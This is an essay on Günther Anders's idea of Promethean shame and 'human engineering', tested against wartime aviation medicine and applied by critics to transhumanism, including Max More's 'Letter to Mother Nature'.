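# Günther Anders on human engineering and its use against transhumanism

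## Promethean shame: why people feel inferior to their machines

Günther Anders (1902–1992), born Günther Stern in Breslau, was a German-Jewish philosopher and critic of technology. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) reports that he studied with Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger, fled to Paris in 1933 and to the United States three years later, and settled in Vienna in 1950, where he became known as an opponent of nuclear weapons. His main work, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, came out in 1956, and a second volume followed in 1980. The four essays in the 1956 volume discuss shame before machines, radio and television, Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot*, and the atom bomb. Christopher John Müller translated the essay on shame as "On Promethean Shame" for his book *Prometheanism* (2016), and his translation of the whole volume came out in 2025 as *The Obsolescence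 of the Human*.

### The Promethean gap

Anders (1956), in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, asks what technology has made of people before they get round to making anything of it. He starts from a lag. People turn out new things without limit, while they themselves change slowly or not at all. The distance between the two grows daily, he thinks, and he names it the Promethean gap, after the Titan of Greek myth who stole fire from the gods for humankind. (The German word, *Gefälle*, means a slope, so some translators write "Promethean gradient".)

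Marxists had already described one such lag, in which ideas trail behind the relations of production. Anders treats it as a single case and adds four more. The first is between making and imagining, since people can make a hydrogen bomb but cannot picture what it would do. The second is between doing and feeling, since they can bomb hundreds of thousands of people but cannot mourn them or feel remorse. The third is between knowledge and conscience, with conscience behind. The fourth, "above all", is between the device and the human body, which was not made to fit the device and lags furthest behind.

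His example of someone caught in the gap is an American bomber pilot. The man had helped to lay waste cities without a second thought, tried after the war to take in what he had done, could not, and fled into a monastery. A year later the papers printed his verdict: "I still don't get it." (The book's last essay proposes that people train their moral imagination for just this kind of failure.)

The gap between people and their products does not in itself show which side should change. Anders refuses to treat the speed of the products as a model for everything else, and thinks it quite possible that devices change too fast and require the impossible of people. This view assumes that human beings are a more or less fixed bodily type, with limits to how far they can adapt. He writes that people have a free hand in building the stage set of their history, but are much less free to change themselves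 as its actors. He calls this obvious rather than demonstrating it, and says that philosophy still has to chart where the limits lie. He is troubled by products that outgrow any human measure. As Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* points out, he does not object to artifice itself, since humans have always needed it to survive.

He also warns readers that he exaggerates on purpose. Most people's souls have only half changed, so an accurate picture of them would be blurred. Anders therefore describes people as if they had already reached the point they are moving toward. He compares this to using a microscope, which also distorts things to make them visible. The comparison is slightly too generous to his method, because a microscope enlarges something that already exists, whereas people may change direction before they reach the point he describes. His portraits can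 therefore show what fully developed Promethean shame would look like, but not how many people feel it.

### T. at the exhibition

On 11 March 1942 Anders, in exile in California, took a guided tour of a technical exhibition with someone he calls T. Anders soon found T. more interesting than the machines. Whenever one of the complicated exhibits began to run, T. lowered his eyes, fell silent and hid his hands behind his back, as though he were ashamed to have brought such heavy, clumsy, outdated tools among such refined machines.

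Anders then withdraws the "as though" in his diary. He decides that T. really was ashamed and that the machines had taken the place that people in authority held for T.'s ancestors. He provisionally calls the feeling Promethean shame and defines it as shame before the "embarrassingly high quality" of things that humans have made.

According to Anders, T. was ashamed of his origin. Engineers calculate a machine down to the last detail, but T. owes his existence to procreation and birth, a blind and very old process that nobody calculated. His blemish is that he was born instead of made, and his imperfect body is a result of that. Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* describes the accompanying desire to be repairable, replaceable or, in today's word, upgradable.

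Very little of this came from T. himself. He was silent for the whole tour and spoke again only long afterwards, and Anders records no remark by him about machines or birth. Anders counts the silence as evidence for his hypothesis, because people hide their shame. Hiding his hands suggests T. was embarrassed by their clumsiness, though awe or discomfort might look much the same. Anders himself makes the step from clumsy hands to the disgrace of birth, and the rest of the essay depends on it.

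Two days later Anders works out what the episode means for the figure of Prometheus. The old Promethean pride lay in owing everything, including oneself, to oneself alone, and was typical of the nineteenth-century self-made man. Anders thinks that someone who now wants to remake his own body has the opposite motive, though he looks like the same man with better tools. Prometheus won too completely, and in front of his own works he asks, "Who am I anyway?" People today want to make themselves because they do not want to be something *unmade*. They are offended that nobody made them at all, which puts them below every manufactured product, and not that God or nature made them without giving them a say.

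*Technological Totalitarianism* says that people feel inferior because they are not products of their own creation. The words "of their own" wrongly suggest that they want to have made themselves. T. wants to have been manufactured, and he doesn't mind by whom, as long as the maker is competent.

On 14 March Anders compares the feeling to an error that Augustine describes in the *Confessions*, in which people confuse maker and made and worship a created thing instead of its creator. T. too ranks the made above the maker. The comparison is limited, because for Augustine human beings are themselves creatures and the honour belongs to God. T. appears as a member of the species that builds the machines, so he owes himself the honour he pays them. Anders concludes that the error shows self-degradation and expressly denies that it shows *superbia*, the sin of pride. He adds a legend from Molussia,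 a country he invented, whose god Bamba created the mountains and then stayed invisible for ever, ashamed that he was not one of them.

Critics who accuse people of playing God when they redesign the body think those people have too high an opinion of themselves, while Anders thinks their opinion of themselves is too low. The later debate depends on this reversal. Two people might ask for the same alteration, one out of pride and the other out of shame. We couldn't tell which was which from the alteration itself, so deciding which criticism applies depends heavily on knowing the motive.

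### Is there such a shame?

Anders reports three objections that his listeners raised when he read the diary entries aloud.

Anders considers the objection that this shame is absurd because we built the devices ourselves and so naturally take pride in them. He replies that, by his estimate, 99 per cent of people had no part in making the machines. Even the workers who did cannot take pride in them, because the factory splits the work into so many separate operations that no finished product bears a trace of anyone in particular. Most people meet products as goods for sale, and shopping streets constantly display what they do not have. A man who sees a computing machine at work for the first time whispers, "My God, what it can do!" rather than exclaiming at what fine fellows we are.

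This answers the claim that everyone must feel proud, but it does not explain shame, since a person without pride may just as well feel wonder or indifference. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the diary. If T. did not help make the machines, it is hard to see why the honour he pays them should be owed to *him*. Anders would have to say that T. shares in the dignity of humankind as the maker, but this relies on the "we" he has just rejected. The shopping street raises a further difficulty, because a person there is ashamed of lacking money. Dawsey makes a related Marxist objection that Anders traces the shame to mechanisation and not to capitalism, and so overlooks how capital shapes technology in the first place.

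Another listener had never observed any such shame. Anders says this is quite possible, for two reasons. First, Promethean shame arises between a person and a thing, so usually nobody else is there to notice it, whereas sexual shame and the other familiar kinds arise between people. Second, ashamed people hide their shame. They want to disappear and cannot, and because their visible shame gives the blemish away, they become ashamed of the shame as well, so the feeling keeps growing. To stop this, they hide the shame instead of the blemish by acting unconcerned or even brazen. Anders compares them to someone in a torn dress who carries on as if there were no tear.

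The idea that nonchalance can hide shame is quite shrewd as psychology, but using it to defend the theory makes the theory much harder to test. T. lowered his eyes, which counts as shame. If he had strolled up to the machines with a joke, that could have counted as hidden shame. If both responses count in favour of the theory, behaviour at an exhibition can't count against it and can't do much to support it either. Grigenti, in *Günther Anders*, says that Anders observed a new feeling spreading among people, but Anders has no way of observing that it is spreading.

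Anders allows that people may notice the shame in themselves, so their testimony could support his claim. His best witness is a hopelessly ill man he visited in a Californian hospital. The man asked whether the doctors could "preserve" him, like fruit, and complained that they had no "spare men" in stock, as one has spare bulbs. His last words were "Isn't it a shame?" Anders tells the story to prove that he means shame literally, and he takes the phrase to express disgrace. But in ordinary English it means "isn't it a pity?", and a dying man can regret having no replacement without feeling disgraced.

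Anders's public example is even weaker. He says that the American authorities took a decision about the Korean War away from General Douglas MacArthur and gave it to an "electric brain", and that MacArthur then became president of an office-machine company. Anders suggests that the general wanted to dominate the devices that had humbled him, but concedes that this may be "philosophy fiction".

The assembly line is a better example for Anders. A worker new to the line has to concentrate hard on becoming automatic, which is a paradox. Then he falls behind because the belt runs too fast, his thoughts wander, or he has an itch. Anders argues that at that moment the worker is dismayed to find a leftover self where a machine part ought to be. Here, at least, we can predict who should feel ashamed and when. We would still have to separate the shame from fear of the foreman, for instance by studying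 people who fall out of step with a machine when nobody is watching and nothing is at stake.

Anders thought a different objection was the strongest, and he leaves it until the end of the essay. The objection is that real shame is shame *before* someone, and devices have no eyes, so "shame" must be a metaphor. In reply, he first defines shame as a failed attempt to identify with oneself, which fails because one meets something that one is not and yet inescapably is. His example is a hunchback who is ashamed of his back precisely because he can do nothing about it. Birth fits this pattern well, since nobody can do anything about having been born. Anders then argues that people who are not busy theorising feel looked at by things all the time, and that even Robinson Crusoe did not run about naked on his island. He suggests that people infer that a thing sees them from the shame they feel before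 it as their superior. He may be right, but Crusoe grew up among people, and it may well have been their gaze that he still felt on the island.

### Ashamed of not being a thing

The remaining complaint was that the shame is trivial. Critics had discussed the "reification" of human beings, their reduction to things, to the point of tedium, and T. looked like one more symptom. Anders's reply, the most original of the three, is that T. is ashamed of not being a thing, rather than of having become one.

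Anders describes this as a new stage in the history of reification. At first people suffer when others treat them as things. Later they accept that things are superior, adopt the standards of things and regard whatever is still unthinglike in themselves as a defect. Finally they feel this directly, without having to judge it, and T. has reached this point. In Anders's phrase, he has deserted to the camp of the devices, and he despises himself as they would despise him if they could. The reply succeeds as far as the concept goes, because someone who resents being used as a tool is in a different state from someone who longs to be a better tool, and a critic who wants to free the first will have nothing to offer the second.

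Anders's everyday example is make-up. He writes that young women will not go out among people without it, and that they feel presentable only once they have turned themselves, as far as the raw material allows, into finished goods. Bare fingernails are "impossible". Nails become fit for the office, or even the kitchen, when they have the same dead, polished finish as the appliances the fingers handle, so that they too look manufactured. For Anders, "naked" has therefore come to mean untreated rather than unclothed, and one can see on any beach that women mind being unclothed far less than being untreated.

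The observation about the finish is good and fits a standard that comes from manufactured goods. It is less informative about whom the woman feels ashamed in front of. People painted their faces long before there were factories, and she dreads going out among *people*. She could be feeling ordinary social shame, with other people judging her by an ideal of beauty taken from devices. Varnish also leaves the hand underneath unchanged, so it would probably not have satisfied the American air force instructor whom Anders quotes next, who told his cadets that the human being was a "faulty construction".

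## Human engineering: training the body to fit the device

Anders took the instructor's remark from Jungk's *Die Zukunft hat schon begonnen*, a journalist's book about the laboratories, test sites and arms factories of the United States. He does not know whether the man was joking, but thinks it makes no difference. Nobody constructed human beings, so they cannot have been constructed badly. Someone who calls them a faulty construction puts them in the same class as aircraft and assumes that everything belongs to that class. Anders can think of no better evidence that a person has deserted to the side of the devices.

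Anders readily grants that machines beat people at strength, speed, precision and calculation. The instructor, however, calls the cadet "faulty" because he sees the cadet as a part that doesn't fit a machine engineers have already built, or at least planned. Raw material wouldn't fit either, but a workman could cut it to size. The body already has a shape, and it is the wrong one, so Anders remarks that such a piece can only be melted down like scrap iron.

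American airmen did talk like this. *The Medical Service of the AAF*, a chapter in the official history of the wartime US Army Air Forces, reports that the air arm's leaders in the 1930s saw the human element as the weakest link in their weapons system. *The Inevitable Climb to Space* (1958), an article in a US Air Force journal, describes man as a "sea-level, low-speed, one-g, 12-hour animal".

It is less clear what such talk proves. The instructor was judging people by the tasks in front of them, and someone who finds the body badly suited to a task can conclude that engineers should build a better cockpit. He favors the machine only if he also thinks the body should be the one to change. Anders has him say that we can hardly ask the devices to change for the sake of parts as unreliable as ourselves, but Anders wrote that sentence for him and quotes only the words "faulty construction"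 from the instructor.

### Free things and rigid people

Anders thinks the instructor would reverse the consoling thought that people are free because they are alive and adaptable, while things are rigid. For the instructor, things are free and the human being is stubborn and out of date. Engineers rebuild the world of products every day for new tasks, so it is never finished, but the rocket builder's body is almost exactly the cave dweller's.

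In a note, Anders corrects his earlier view on this point. In 1930 he had defined the human being as indefinite and free, much as Jean-Paul Sartre soon would, but he had based this on a comparison with animals. He now says that we live among light-bulb factories and radio sets rather than bees, crabs and chimpanzees, and that our freedom looks much smaller when we compare ourselves with technology.

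The new comparison is also flawed, because Anders sets a whole succession of products against one kind of body. A single aircraft is at least as fixed as its pilot when it leaves the factory, and no aircraft of the time could redesign itself. What he calls the freedom of things is really the freedom of human engineers to replace them. The body does still lag behind its devices, since an air force could order a new aeroplane and have it within a few years but could not order a new body for the pilot.

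This is why Anders calls the human being "the saboteur of his own achievements", though the sabotage is unintentional. An aircraft could fly higher or a rocket could reach a planet, but the plan fails because the person on board would not survive. Today Icarus falls because he himself gives out, not the wax. One remedy is to stay at home and send instruments, which Anders pictures as a lame father sending servants along with his gifted children. *The Inevitable Climb to Space* also asks why planners do not eliminate man from the effort altogether. The other remedy is to work on the body.

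### Finding the limit and moving it

Anders translates "human engineering" as engineering work *on* the human being. He also calls it *imitatio instrumentorum*, modeled on the imitation of Christ. People cannot become devices, but they can try to hinder them less. Political Theology Network extends the term to social media, but in Anders's essay it refers to a fairly specific procedure.

1. The experimenter exposes the body to unnatural conditions and finds the point that it can only just bear.
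2. He drills the body at that point until the barely bearable has become a habit.
3. He moves the limit out a little further, "behind the back" of the body, and begins drilling again.

According to Anders, the human engineer looks for places where the body is still undefined and can take a new shape, which the device determines. The engineer has no interest in what the body is like by nature. If a device needs an operator who can withstand freezing, people build a freezing chamber and train in it. They build low-pressure chambers to train for low pressure and centrifuges to train for centrifugal force.

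A US Navy experiment in 1946 closely matches the low-pressure case. Four volunteers lived for 34 days in a steel chamber, twelve feet by ten by seven, at the Navy's air station in Pensacola, Florida. According to the American Alpine Club's *Operation Everest, 1946*, the crew outside lowered the pressure to simulate a further climb of 500 to 2,000 feet each day. Some forty doctors, mechanics and technicians ran the controls and tested the men. According to Isegoria's *Operation Everest*, planners had thought pressurised cabins impractical in battle, so the Navy studied whether air crews could acclimatise in a chamber instead.

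Anders's steps fit this case quite well. The limit comes from *The Medical Service of the AAF*, which puts the first symptoms of oxygen shortage at about 10,000 feet and says that most people lose consciousness and come close to death between 18,000 and 25,000. The drill raised the simulated altitude by an average of about 850 feet a day for five weeks, and each day's height became the starting point for the next. The chamber eventually simulated 29,000 feet, roughly the height of Everest, and two of the four men reached it.

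The training was also of little use to an air force. According to the same official account, 40,000 to 45,000 feet is just about tolerable with an ordinary oxygen supply. Five weeks of training had gained between 4,000 and 11,000 feet, while breathing equipment gained at least 15,000 without any acclimatisation. Anyone who cared only about getting the most out of the aircraft would have worked on the equipment and left the body alone. "Metamorphosis" also overstates what happened in the chamber. The men were using a capacity that mountaineers also use, and that fades after a few weeks at sea level. Anders could reply that this is exactly what he means by a soft spot, but then the body's own nature determined what the training could achieve, and the experimenters had to find out what that nature was.

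*The Medical Service of the AAF* says that researchers needed to know the body's reactions in order to develop protective devices and establish the limits within which a flyer could function. They studied these reactions in low-pressure chambers and a giant centrifuge. One of the devices, the anti-G suit, gave the pilot some protection against centrifugal force without changing his body. The chapter's wording does give Anders some support, because it credits the research with "permitting men to fly the machines that were built", which implies that the machines came first.

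Anders insists that none of this is medicine. Doctors also refuse to accept the body as fate, but human engineering is revolutionary because it aims to overthrow the body's existing order and set up a new one for each device. Adapting Marx's line about philosophers, Anders gives it the motto that interpreting the body is not enough and one must also change it. He does not say what medicine does instead, but presumably a doctor takes the healthy body as the standard and tries to restore the patient to it. The air forces' flight surgeons had duties of both kinds. A flight surgeon was the flyer's private physician and confidant, but he also had to keep as many men fit for flying as possible. The official history describes these duties as often "mutually antagonistic".

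### What the device needs

Anders thinks advertising has already reversed the usual market order, in which a firm supplies what a person needs. The firm now makes the product first and then creates demand for it, though the customer still appears to be the one with the need. In human engineering even that appearance is gone, because the demand comes from the device's requirements and people try to supply bodies that meet them better.

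Anders argues that people come to treat what a device could do as a moral obligation. The aircraft *could* fly higher if the pilot could stand it, so people begin to regard the higher flight as due, and then as something that ought to happen. Earlier teachers held that it was wrong to neglect a child's talents, but Anders says that devices are now the talented ones and that people feel it is wrong to stand in their way. He sees this attitude in people who are angered by protests against the hydrogen bomb, as if the protesters were holding back a child prodigy.

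I think Anders has identified a real habit of mind, the bad inference that something should be done because it is possible. But a device doesn't need anything. Isegoria mentions air forces that kept pilots in the mountains for weeks so that they could fly higher than their adversaries, so the demand came from the enemy. The official history describes how higher commands pressed each commander to keep men flying, and how senior medical officers passed the pressure down to the doctors below them. Anders leaves all these people out. Perhaps he is only describing how things seem to the man in the chamber, but then he is describing an illusion, and a critic should want to know who gave the order. Dawsey objects that Anders overlooks capital, and here he similarly overlooks military pressures.

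### An initiation rite

The experiments remind Anders of ethnologists' accounts of puberty rites, the ordeals that young people went through before their clan accepted them as adults. The test subject also submits to torment in order to count afterwards. But here the devices take the place of the adults, so growing up means leaving humanity behind. Anders calls this the climax of dehumanisation. He says it makes the old complaint that working conditions use the worker look harmless, because the test subject wants to be used and worries only that there may be a limit to it.

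This doesn't frighten the trained operator because he longs to be a device, so "dehumanising" is no reproach to him. A device exists for one function, and its owner merely puts up with its other effects, such as the heat from a light bulb. The operator likewise has to make one particular movement at a given height, speed, pressure and reaction time. His performance may be superhuman, but the man himself has become an appendage to it. When asked what will become of him as a human being, he answers "his business" and jerks his thumb over his shoulder at some department that may not exist. Anders compares him to patients who would rather not know how ill they are, because that is the doctor's affair. He also recalls that when he was a worker in California, he heard no phrase as often as "forget about it".

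This is the best observed part of the discussion, and it explains how a moral warning can fail to reach the people it concerns, but it describes flyers much less well. A flyer lost status and pay if a doctor grounded him, and if he was passed fit he might be sent back to combat ill or afraid. *The Medical Service of the AAF* says that conflict over this was inevitable, and flyers who fought over their own fate had not left it to another department. Flight surgeons themselves carried out most of the tests of safety devices and survival procedures, at great personal risk, to make flying less dangerous for others.

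The comparison with a puberty rite fits only in part. A puberty rite ends, whereas Anders's third step sends the candidate back into the chamber. Also, the group that a flyer joined consisted of other flyers. The official history describes their "mystical unity" against everyone else and quotes the French novelist André Malraux: "Aviation united them as childbirth makes all women one." Malraux's comparison is a poor match for Anders's account, in which people are ashamed of having been born.

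### What Americans meant by human engineering

In American technical usage, "human engineering" mostly meant fitting devices to people, whereas Anders describes training the body to fit the device. The encyclopedia article *Engineering Psychology* gives the term as the general American name for human factors engineering, and describes engineering psychology, a branch of that field, as designing machines, tools and jobs to match the abilities and limitations of their users. The first textbook, by Alphonse Chapanis, Wendell Garner and Clifford Morgan, came out in 1949 and was concerned with "the design of machines for human use", as quoted in *Historical Foundations of Human Factors*. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society recalls the post-war hope of matching technology to humans "rather than the other way around".

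On the B-17 bomber, human engineers changed the controls rather than the pilots' bodies. Pilots had crashed while landing and taxiing because they confused the controls for the wheels and the flaps. The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022) describes how controls with shapes that pilots could tell apart by touch virtually ended the confusion. The psychologists Fitts and Jones concluded that so-called pilot error came from a mismatch between how others assumed pilots should work and how they really did. Their discipline's home at Wright Field in Ohio later became the Air Force's Human Engineering Division. The Library of Congress catalogues the division's history, *50 Years of Human Engineering* by Green, Self and Ellifritt (1995), under the design and construction of airplanes.

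Anders also discusses an error involving a lever. In May 1956 an American hydrogen bomb missed its target by six kilometres because, he reports, the pilot had failed to operate a lever. General Thomas Power explained that such things can happen when one is dealing with human beings. Anders takes this to mean that people are a source of error and don't really belong near so perfect a device. A human engineer in the American sense would have wanted to check whether the lever's design contributed to the error.

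Anders writes as if his contemporaries had given this name to their attempts to transform themselves, but they mostly used it for something else, so the term cannot be read as an admission of such attempts. He could have noticed this in his own source, Jungk, who mentions efforts to adapt machines to the human psyche, although Jungk finds them rather playful or sectarian so far.

The practice Anders describes remains even without the name. The official history traces "human engineering" to Malcolm Grow, a flight surgeon who founded a laboratory at Wright Field in 1934 to study the medical side of equipment and the effects of flight on the body. Designing for people can also mean treating them as components. The designers' handbook *Human Engineering* has sections on "human reliability" and "the human as an information processor". Anders was right that engineers had begun to write specifications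 for people. But his argument about shame depends on a wish for the body to yield to the machine, and an engineer who reads the specification and alters the machine shows no sign of that wish.

### Exaggeration as a method

Anders can answer this kind of checking, because he told his readers at the start that he would exaggerate. He defends the exaggeration partly by comparing it with a microscope. He also argues that the age is already forcing people to change by exaggerated means, and gives human engineering as his example. On this defence, his account only exaggerates in words what people are already producing by exaggeration.

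This defence is circular when human engineering itself is in question. If the practice entitles Anders to exaggerate, he first has to establish soberly what it is and how far it goes. Operation Everest had four subjects, whereas Anders writes about "the contemporary" in general.

A writer who exaggerates a tendency also has to know its direction. Jungk travelled to see this America for himself, and he too describes employers who test people, use them to the limit and throw them away like tools. Yet he thought the country was reaching for God's throne, and called Prometheus a tame bungler compared with his American descendants. Anders, who used Jungk's book, instead saw people who were ashamed of themselves.

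## How critics apply the analysis to transhumanism

Transhumanists want to change the body far more than the Navy tried to in its steel chamber, and they sound cheerful about it. Several critics have gone back to Anders because he gives them a reason to distrust that cheerfulness, even though Jungk's picture of people reaching for God's throne seems at first to fit transhumanists better than Anders's picture of people ashamed of themselves.

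The philosopher Max More's *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* quotes the movement's own FAQ, which defines transhumanism as the view that it is possible and desirable to fundamentally improve the human condition through applied reason, especially with technologies that would end ageing and greatly enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. More adds that we owe human nature no allegiance because it is only one point on an evolutionary path, and that people who changed themselves enough would become "posthuman". He first set out the philosophy under this name in 1990, so Anders had no such movement to address in 1956, although the biologist Julian Huxley published a short chapter called "Transhumanism" in 1957.

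*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) favours wide personal choice about such changes. It also says that not all change is progress, so transhumanists need some standard for telling which changes are. The critics object to where that standard comes from.

### From shame to enhancement

The critics put it in different ways, but their reasoning comes down to roughly this:

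1. People who live among devices come to judge themselves by what devices do well, such as speed, precision, storage and easy repair.
2. They have borrowed these standards from the devices, and have no separate reason to think that a human being should meet them.
3. So when they call a change to the body an improvement, they mean that it brings the body closer to a device. The change is human engineering under another name.

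Suppose a woman feels stupid because her phone holds a thousand numbers and she can remember six, so she buys a memory implant. Compared with the phone, she has improved, but nobody has yet given her a reason for people to remember phone numbers.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. The first step is a claim about psychology, and it could be true of people who also have excellent reasons for what they want. The third step follows only if they have no such reasons.

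Political Theology Network's *Gunther Anders as Prophet* states the first step plainly, saying that beside our seemingly pristine tools, we come to hate the frailty of our flesh. Babette Babich covers all three steps in a 2019 essay for the Hannah Arendt Center on Heidegger, Anders and Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who expects people to merge with their technology. For the first, she interprets the wish to be manufactured as a wish for interchangeable parts, perhaps with serial numbers. For the second, she relies on Anders's claim that people now take their obligations from what gadgets can do. For the third, she inserts a remark into a passage by Anders about people who try to "improve" themselves, noting that advertising agencies and apologists for transhumanism now prefer to say "enhance".

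That remark rather hastily assumes what is in dispute, that Kurzweil's readers, like the people in Anders's passage, want to make up for the "sabotage" of having been born. One of Babich's examples also counts against the second step. At fifteen, on his way home from France after the First World War, Anders saw a line of men at a railway station who seemed to begin at the hip. They were soldiers propped against the wall on their stumps, waiting for a train. "These are transhumans," Babich writes, because nobody needs to tell such men that their wheelchairs and artificial limbs are part of them. But a man who has lost his legs wants artificial ones in order to walk, which he wanted to do before he ever saw a prosthesis, and he judges the new legs by the old ones.

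Her question about what to do with the old iPhone when the new one arrives is more useful to the critics. People who measure themselves against devices have chosen a standard that changes with every new model, so any upgrade will soon leave them out of date again. This is a reason to doubt the standard even if nobody feels ashamed.

*On the Soul and Its Discontents*, the Political Theology Network essay on the wish to be upgradable, extends human engineering to everyday digital devices. It uses the term for any case in which our things programme us and we adapt to them. The essayist thinks that military training perfected this and that social media now does it on a mass scale, to users who swallow whatever they are given, like the force-fed geese in one of Anders's metaphors. The extension helps the critics by making the transhumanist look like someone who openly requests what most people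 already undergo. But it blurs the difference between a habit and an altered body. A man who checks his phone every ten minutes has adapted to it, yet he may lose the habit on a two-week holiday, and he need not think that being more like the phone would make him a better man. If he counts as a case of human engineering, the term no longer explains what would be wrong with an implant.

### Dupuy and the wish to be made

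The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy had already used Anders against such projects in 2008. His *Cybernetics Is An Antihumanism*, published by Metanexus, discusses a programme to join nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, the subject of a US National Science Foundation report on "improving human performance". Dupuy thinks that the programme's champions object to birth as well as to death, and can't accept that we come into the world for no reason. He sums up their attitude in Anders's formula that human beings are ashamed to have been born instead of made. His best evidence is a remark by the science writer Damien Broderick, who expects human designers of nanosystems to bypass "all this Darwinian wandering" and succeed at once. T. also preferred calculated things to things that merely came about, though Broderick is talking about nanosystems, not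 himself.

Dupuy then draws on Sartre's idea that people strive to become their own makers. Only a thing is simply what it is, so a man who had made himself would have lost his freedom. This moves away from T.'s shame and back towards the old Promethean pride, and Dupuy speaks of an "overweening ambition and pride" that ends by making humankind obsolete. He links the two through a general rule that people cannot raise themselves to the rank of designer without lowering themselves to the rank of object.

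In *Dupuy's "anti-humanism" paper* (2008), the Australian philosopher Russell Blackford rejects Dupuy's rule. He argues that people who exercise, read self-help books for the shy or drink coffee in the morning treat themselves as objects in the sense of things that one can act on and change, but not as *mere* objects, which lack feeling, reason and moral standing. This seems right, and it defeats Dupuy's rule as a general law. It doesn't apply to Anders's case, because T. fits neither description. He knows that he is not a thing and considers this a fault in himself.

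### The gap and genetic engineering

A March 2026 essay in Public Discourse starts from the Promethean gap instead of the shame. The essayist tells of a two-day meeting at which technology entrepreneurs spoke on the first day and had all left by the second, when it was the turn of the religious leaders and philosophers. The explanation offered is that the entrepreneurs' inventions have outrun anything they can morally imagine, so they cannot even picture what accountability would look like. (People leave conferences early for all sorts of reasons, so the story is weak evidence.)

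The essayist then cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who observed in the early 1970s that technology had begun to reach into the nature of existence, whereas steam engines had remained outside us. Jonas was thinking of chemistry, but the essayist applies his point to genetic engineering. Together, the two ideas make a fairly strong argument. Genetic engineers have in theory unlimited power to change what a human being is, and nobody can imagine the result, so nobody is in a position to approve it.

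This argument does not depend on anyone's motives, since a proud engineer and an ashamed one are equally unable to picture the outcome. It applies best to large, irreversible changes. It is much weaker against a small change whose effects we can picture, such as removing one inherited disease.

The essayist is less reliable on shame itself, saying that people feel it when they find themselves reduced to things. Anders thought T. had left that older complaint behind. The essayist also objects that Anders has no account of human nature for judging whether an invention enhances people or degrades them, and recommends a Christian one. The objection exposes a limit in the second step. A critic can show that people are judging themselves by a faulty standard without having a better one, but she needs a standard of her own to tell them that they have not been diminished.

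### Hubris and shame

Critics commonly accuse enhancement of hubris. The American political philosopher Michael Sandel objects that it expresses a drive to mastery, and that people who give in to this drive lose their sense of life as a gift. Sandel thinks someone who buys an implant wants too much control, while Anders thinks the buyer has given up control over what counts as good. Sandel recommends humility, but T. is already too humble before machines and is ashamed of the very thing Sandel calls a gift, a life that nobody designed.

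More has replied to an argument like Sandel's, which asks us to behold human nature rather than mould it. He thinks that worries about losing humility, responsibility and solidarity are poorly supported and come down to fear of the unknown. Even if this reply answers the charge of hubris, it does not apply to Anders, who was not asking for more humility.

Dupuy stands somewhere between the two. He sets aside the accusation of "playing God", pointing out that the Bible presents human beings as God's co-creators. Scientists who boast trouble him less than those who tell their critics that they are doing nothing out of the ordinary, a false humility he regards as the height of pride.

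### Max More's letter

A transhumanist text should show which description fits better. In *A Letter to Mother Nature*, More (2009) writes on behalf of humanity, as a grown child would to a parent. He had read the letter aloud at a conference in Berkeley about ten years earlier. In it, he thanks nature for language, reason and empathy, complains that she did "a poor job" in many other ways, and announces seven amendments to the human constitution.

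| Amendment | What More demands | What he measures the body against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An end to ageing and unchosen death | A very old wish, in the language of packaged goods ("expiration date") |
| 2 | Sharper senses, and new ones | Other animals |
| 3 | More working memory and intelligence | No stated standard |
| 4 | A "metabrain" of sensors and processors | Self-awareness and control of one's emotions, by means of a device |
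| 5 | Repair of the defects evolution left, and complete choice of bodily form | A design that somebody could have got right |
| 6 | Healthier motives and more refined emotions | Each individual's own judgement |
| 7 | Bodies that are no longer purely biological | Capacities that technology could add |

The fifth and seventh amendments best support the critics' argument. Describing a species as having defects repeats the idea behind the air force instructor's "faulty construction", and Anders's answer applies again. More knows that nobody constructed us and uses Mother Nature as a joke, but the joke works only if readers are willing to picture the body as a product whose maker forgot to include the operating manual. He also complains that we function only under narrow environmental conditions, a complaint an air force doctor could have made. However, "defect" can simply mean something that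 hurts the person who has it, and a bad back is a defect in that sense whether or not anyone designed it.

The first amendment is much harder for the critics. More's opening complaints are about disease, ageing and death, which people wanted to escape long before they had machines to envy. More counts the alchemists who searched for an elixir of life as forerunners. Nick Bostrom's history of transhumanist thought goes back to Francis Bacon's 1620 plan to master nature through science and so improve human life. The aim of the sixth amendment is also old, since moralists have long told people to control their tempers.

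A critic can answer that an old aim may take a new form. TripleAmpersand's *Promethean Shame in the Age of Rationalist Cults* (2025) cites the American entrepreneur Bryan Johnson as proof that Promethean shame persists. Johnson tries to put off death by optimising every part of his life with data, and his methods include gene therapy, plasma transfusions and up to 100 supplements a day. He once walked out of an interview in Mumbai because of the polluted air, wearing a shirt that read "Don't Die". The essayist attributes this to shame at being mortal beside technologies that have no such natural limit. But fear of death explains the shirt just as well, and most machines wear out long before people do. Only the measuring looks borrowed from devices. We could tell shame from fear of death by asking whether someone like Johnson would accept extra years that no instrument could record, and whether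 he would keep improving his scores once doing so no longer added years.

The tone of More's letter does not fit shame very well. T. was ashamed of having been born, whereas More's humans thank their mother, promise to make her proud and sign themselves her "ambitious human offspring". A critic could reply that the good humour hides the shame, but Anders's theory became almost untestable when he used that defence. Without that assumption, two of the letter's demands look like Anders's human engineering and several do not, and the people making them sound more like the nineteenth-century self-made man than like T.

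### Motives, choices and capital

Transhumanists can also reply that the origin of a wish does not determine whether it is worth fulfilling. A man who takes up swimming because he is ashamed of his body still gets a stronger heart. The critics should concede this and make a narrower claim about evidence. If people who live among fast machines would admire speed whether or not it did them any good, their admiration is not evidence that it does. Transhumanists then need to give a reason that does not depend on the comparison with machines. Such a reason is easy to give for curing a disease. More's reason for ceasing to be purely biological is that biology limits our capacities, but we would still need to know which capacities he means and what they are for. The third step then becomes the weaker but more defensible claim that we don't know the change is an improvement until someone supplies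 such a reason.

Another objection is that people may choose enhancement for their own ends. More says that technologies should be means to a better life and never ends in themselves, and Blackford thinks that a modification is worth making if it really advances our values. Anders might reply that our values already favor the devices, but a critic who says this about every choice ignores people's own reasons for choosing. A better reply is that people can freely choose to adapt themselves to devices. A warehouse worker might take a stimulant to keep up with a sorting machine because he wants to keep his job. He has chosen the means to his own end, but he is still altering his body to suit a device.

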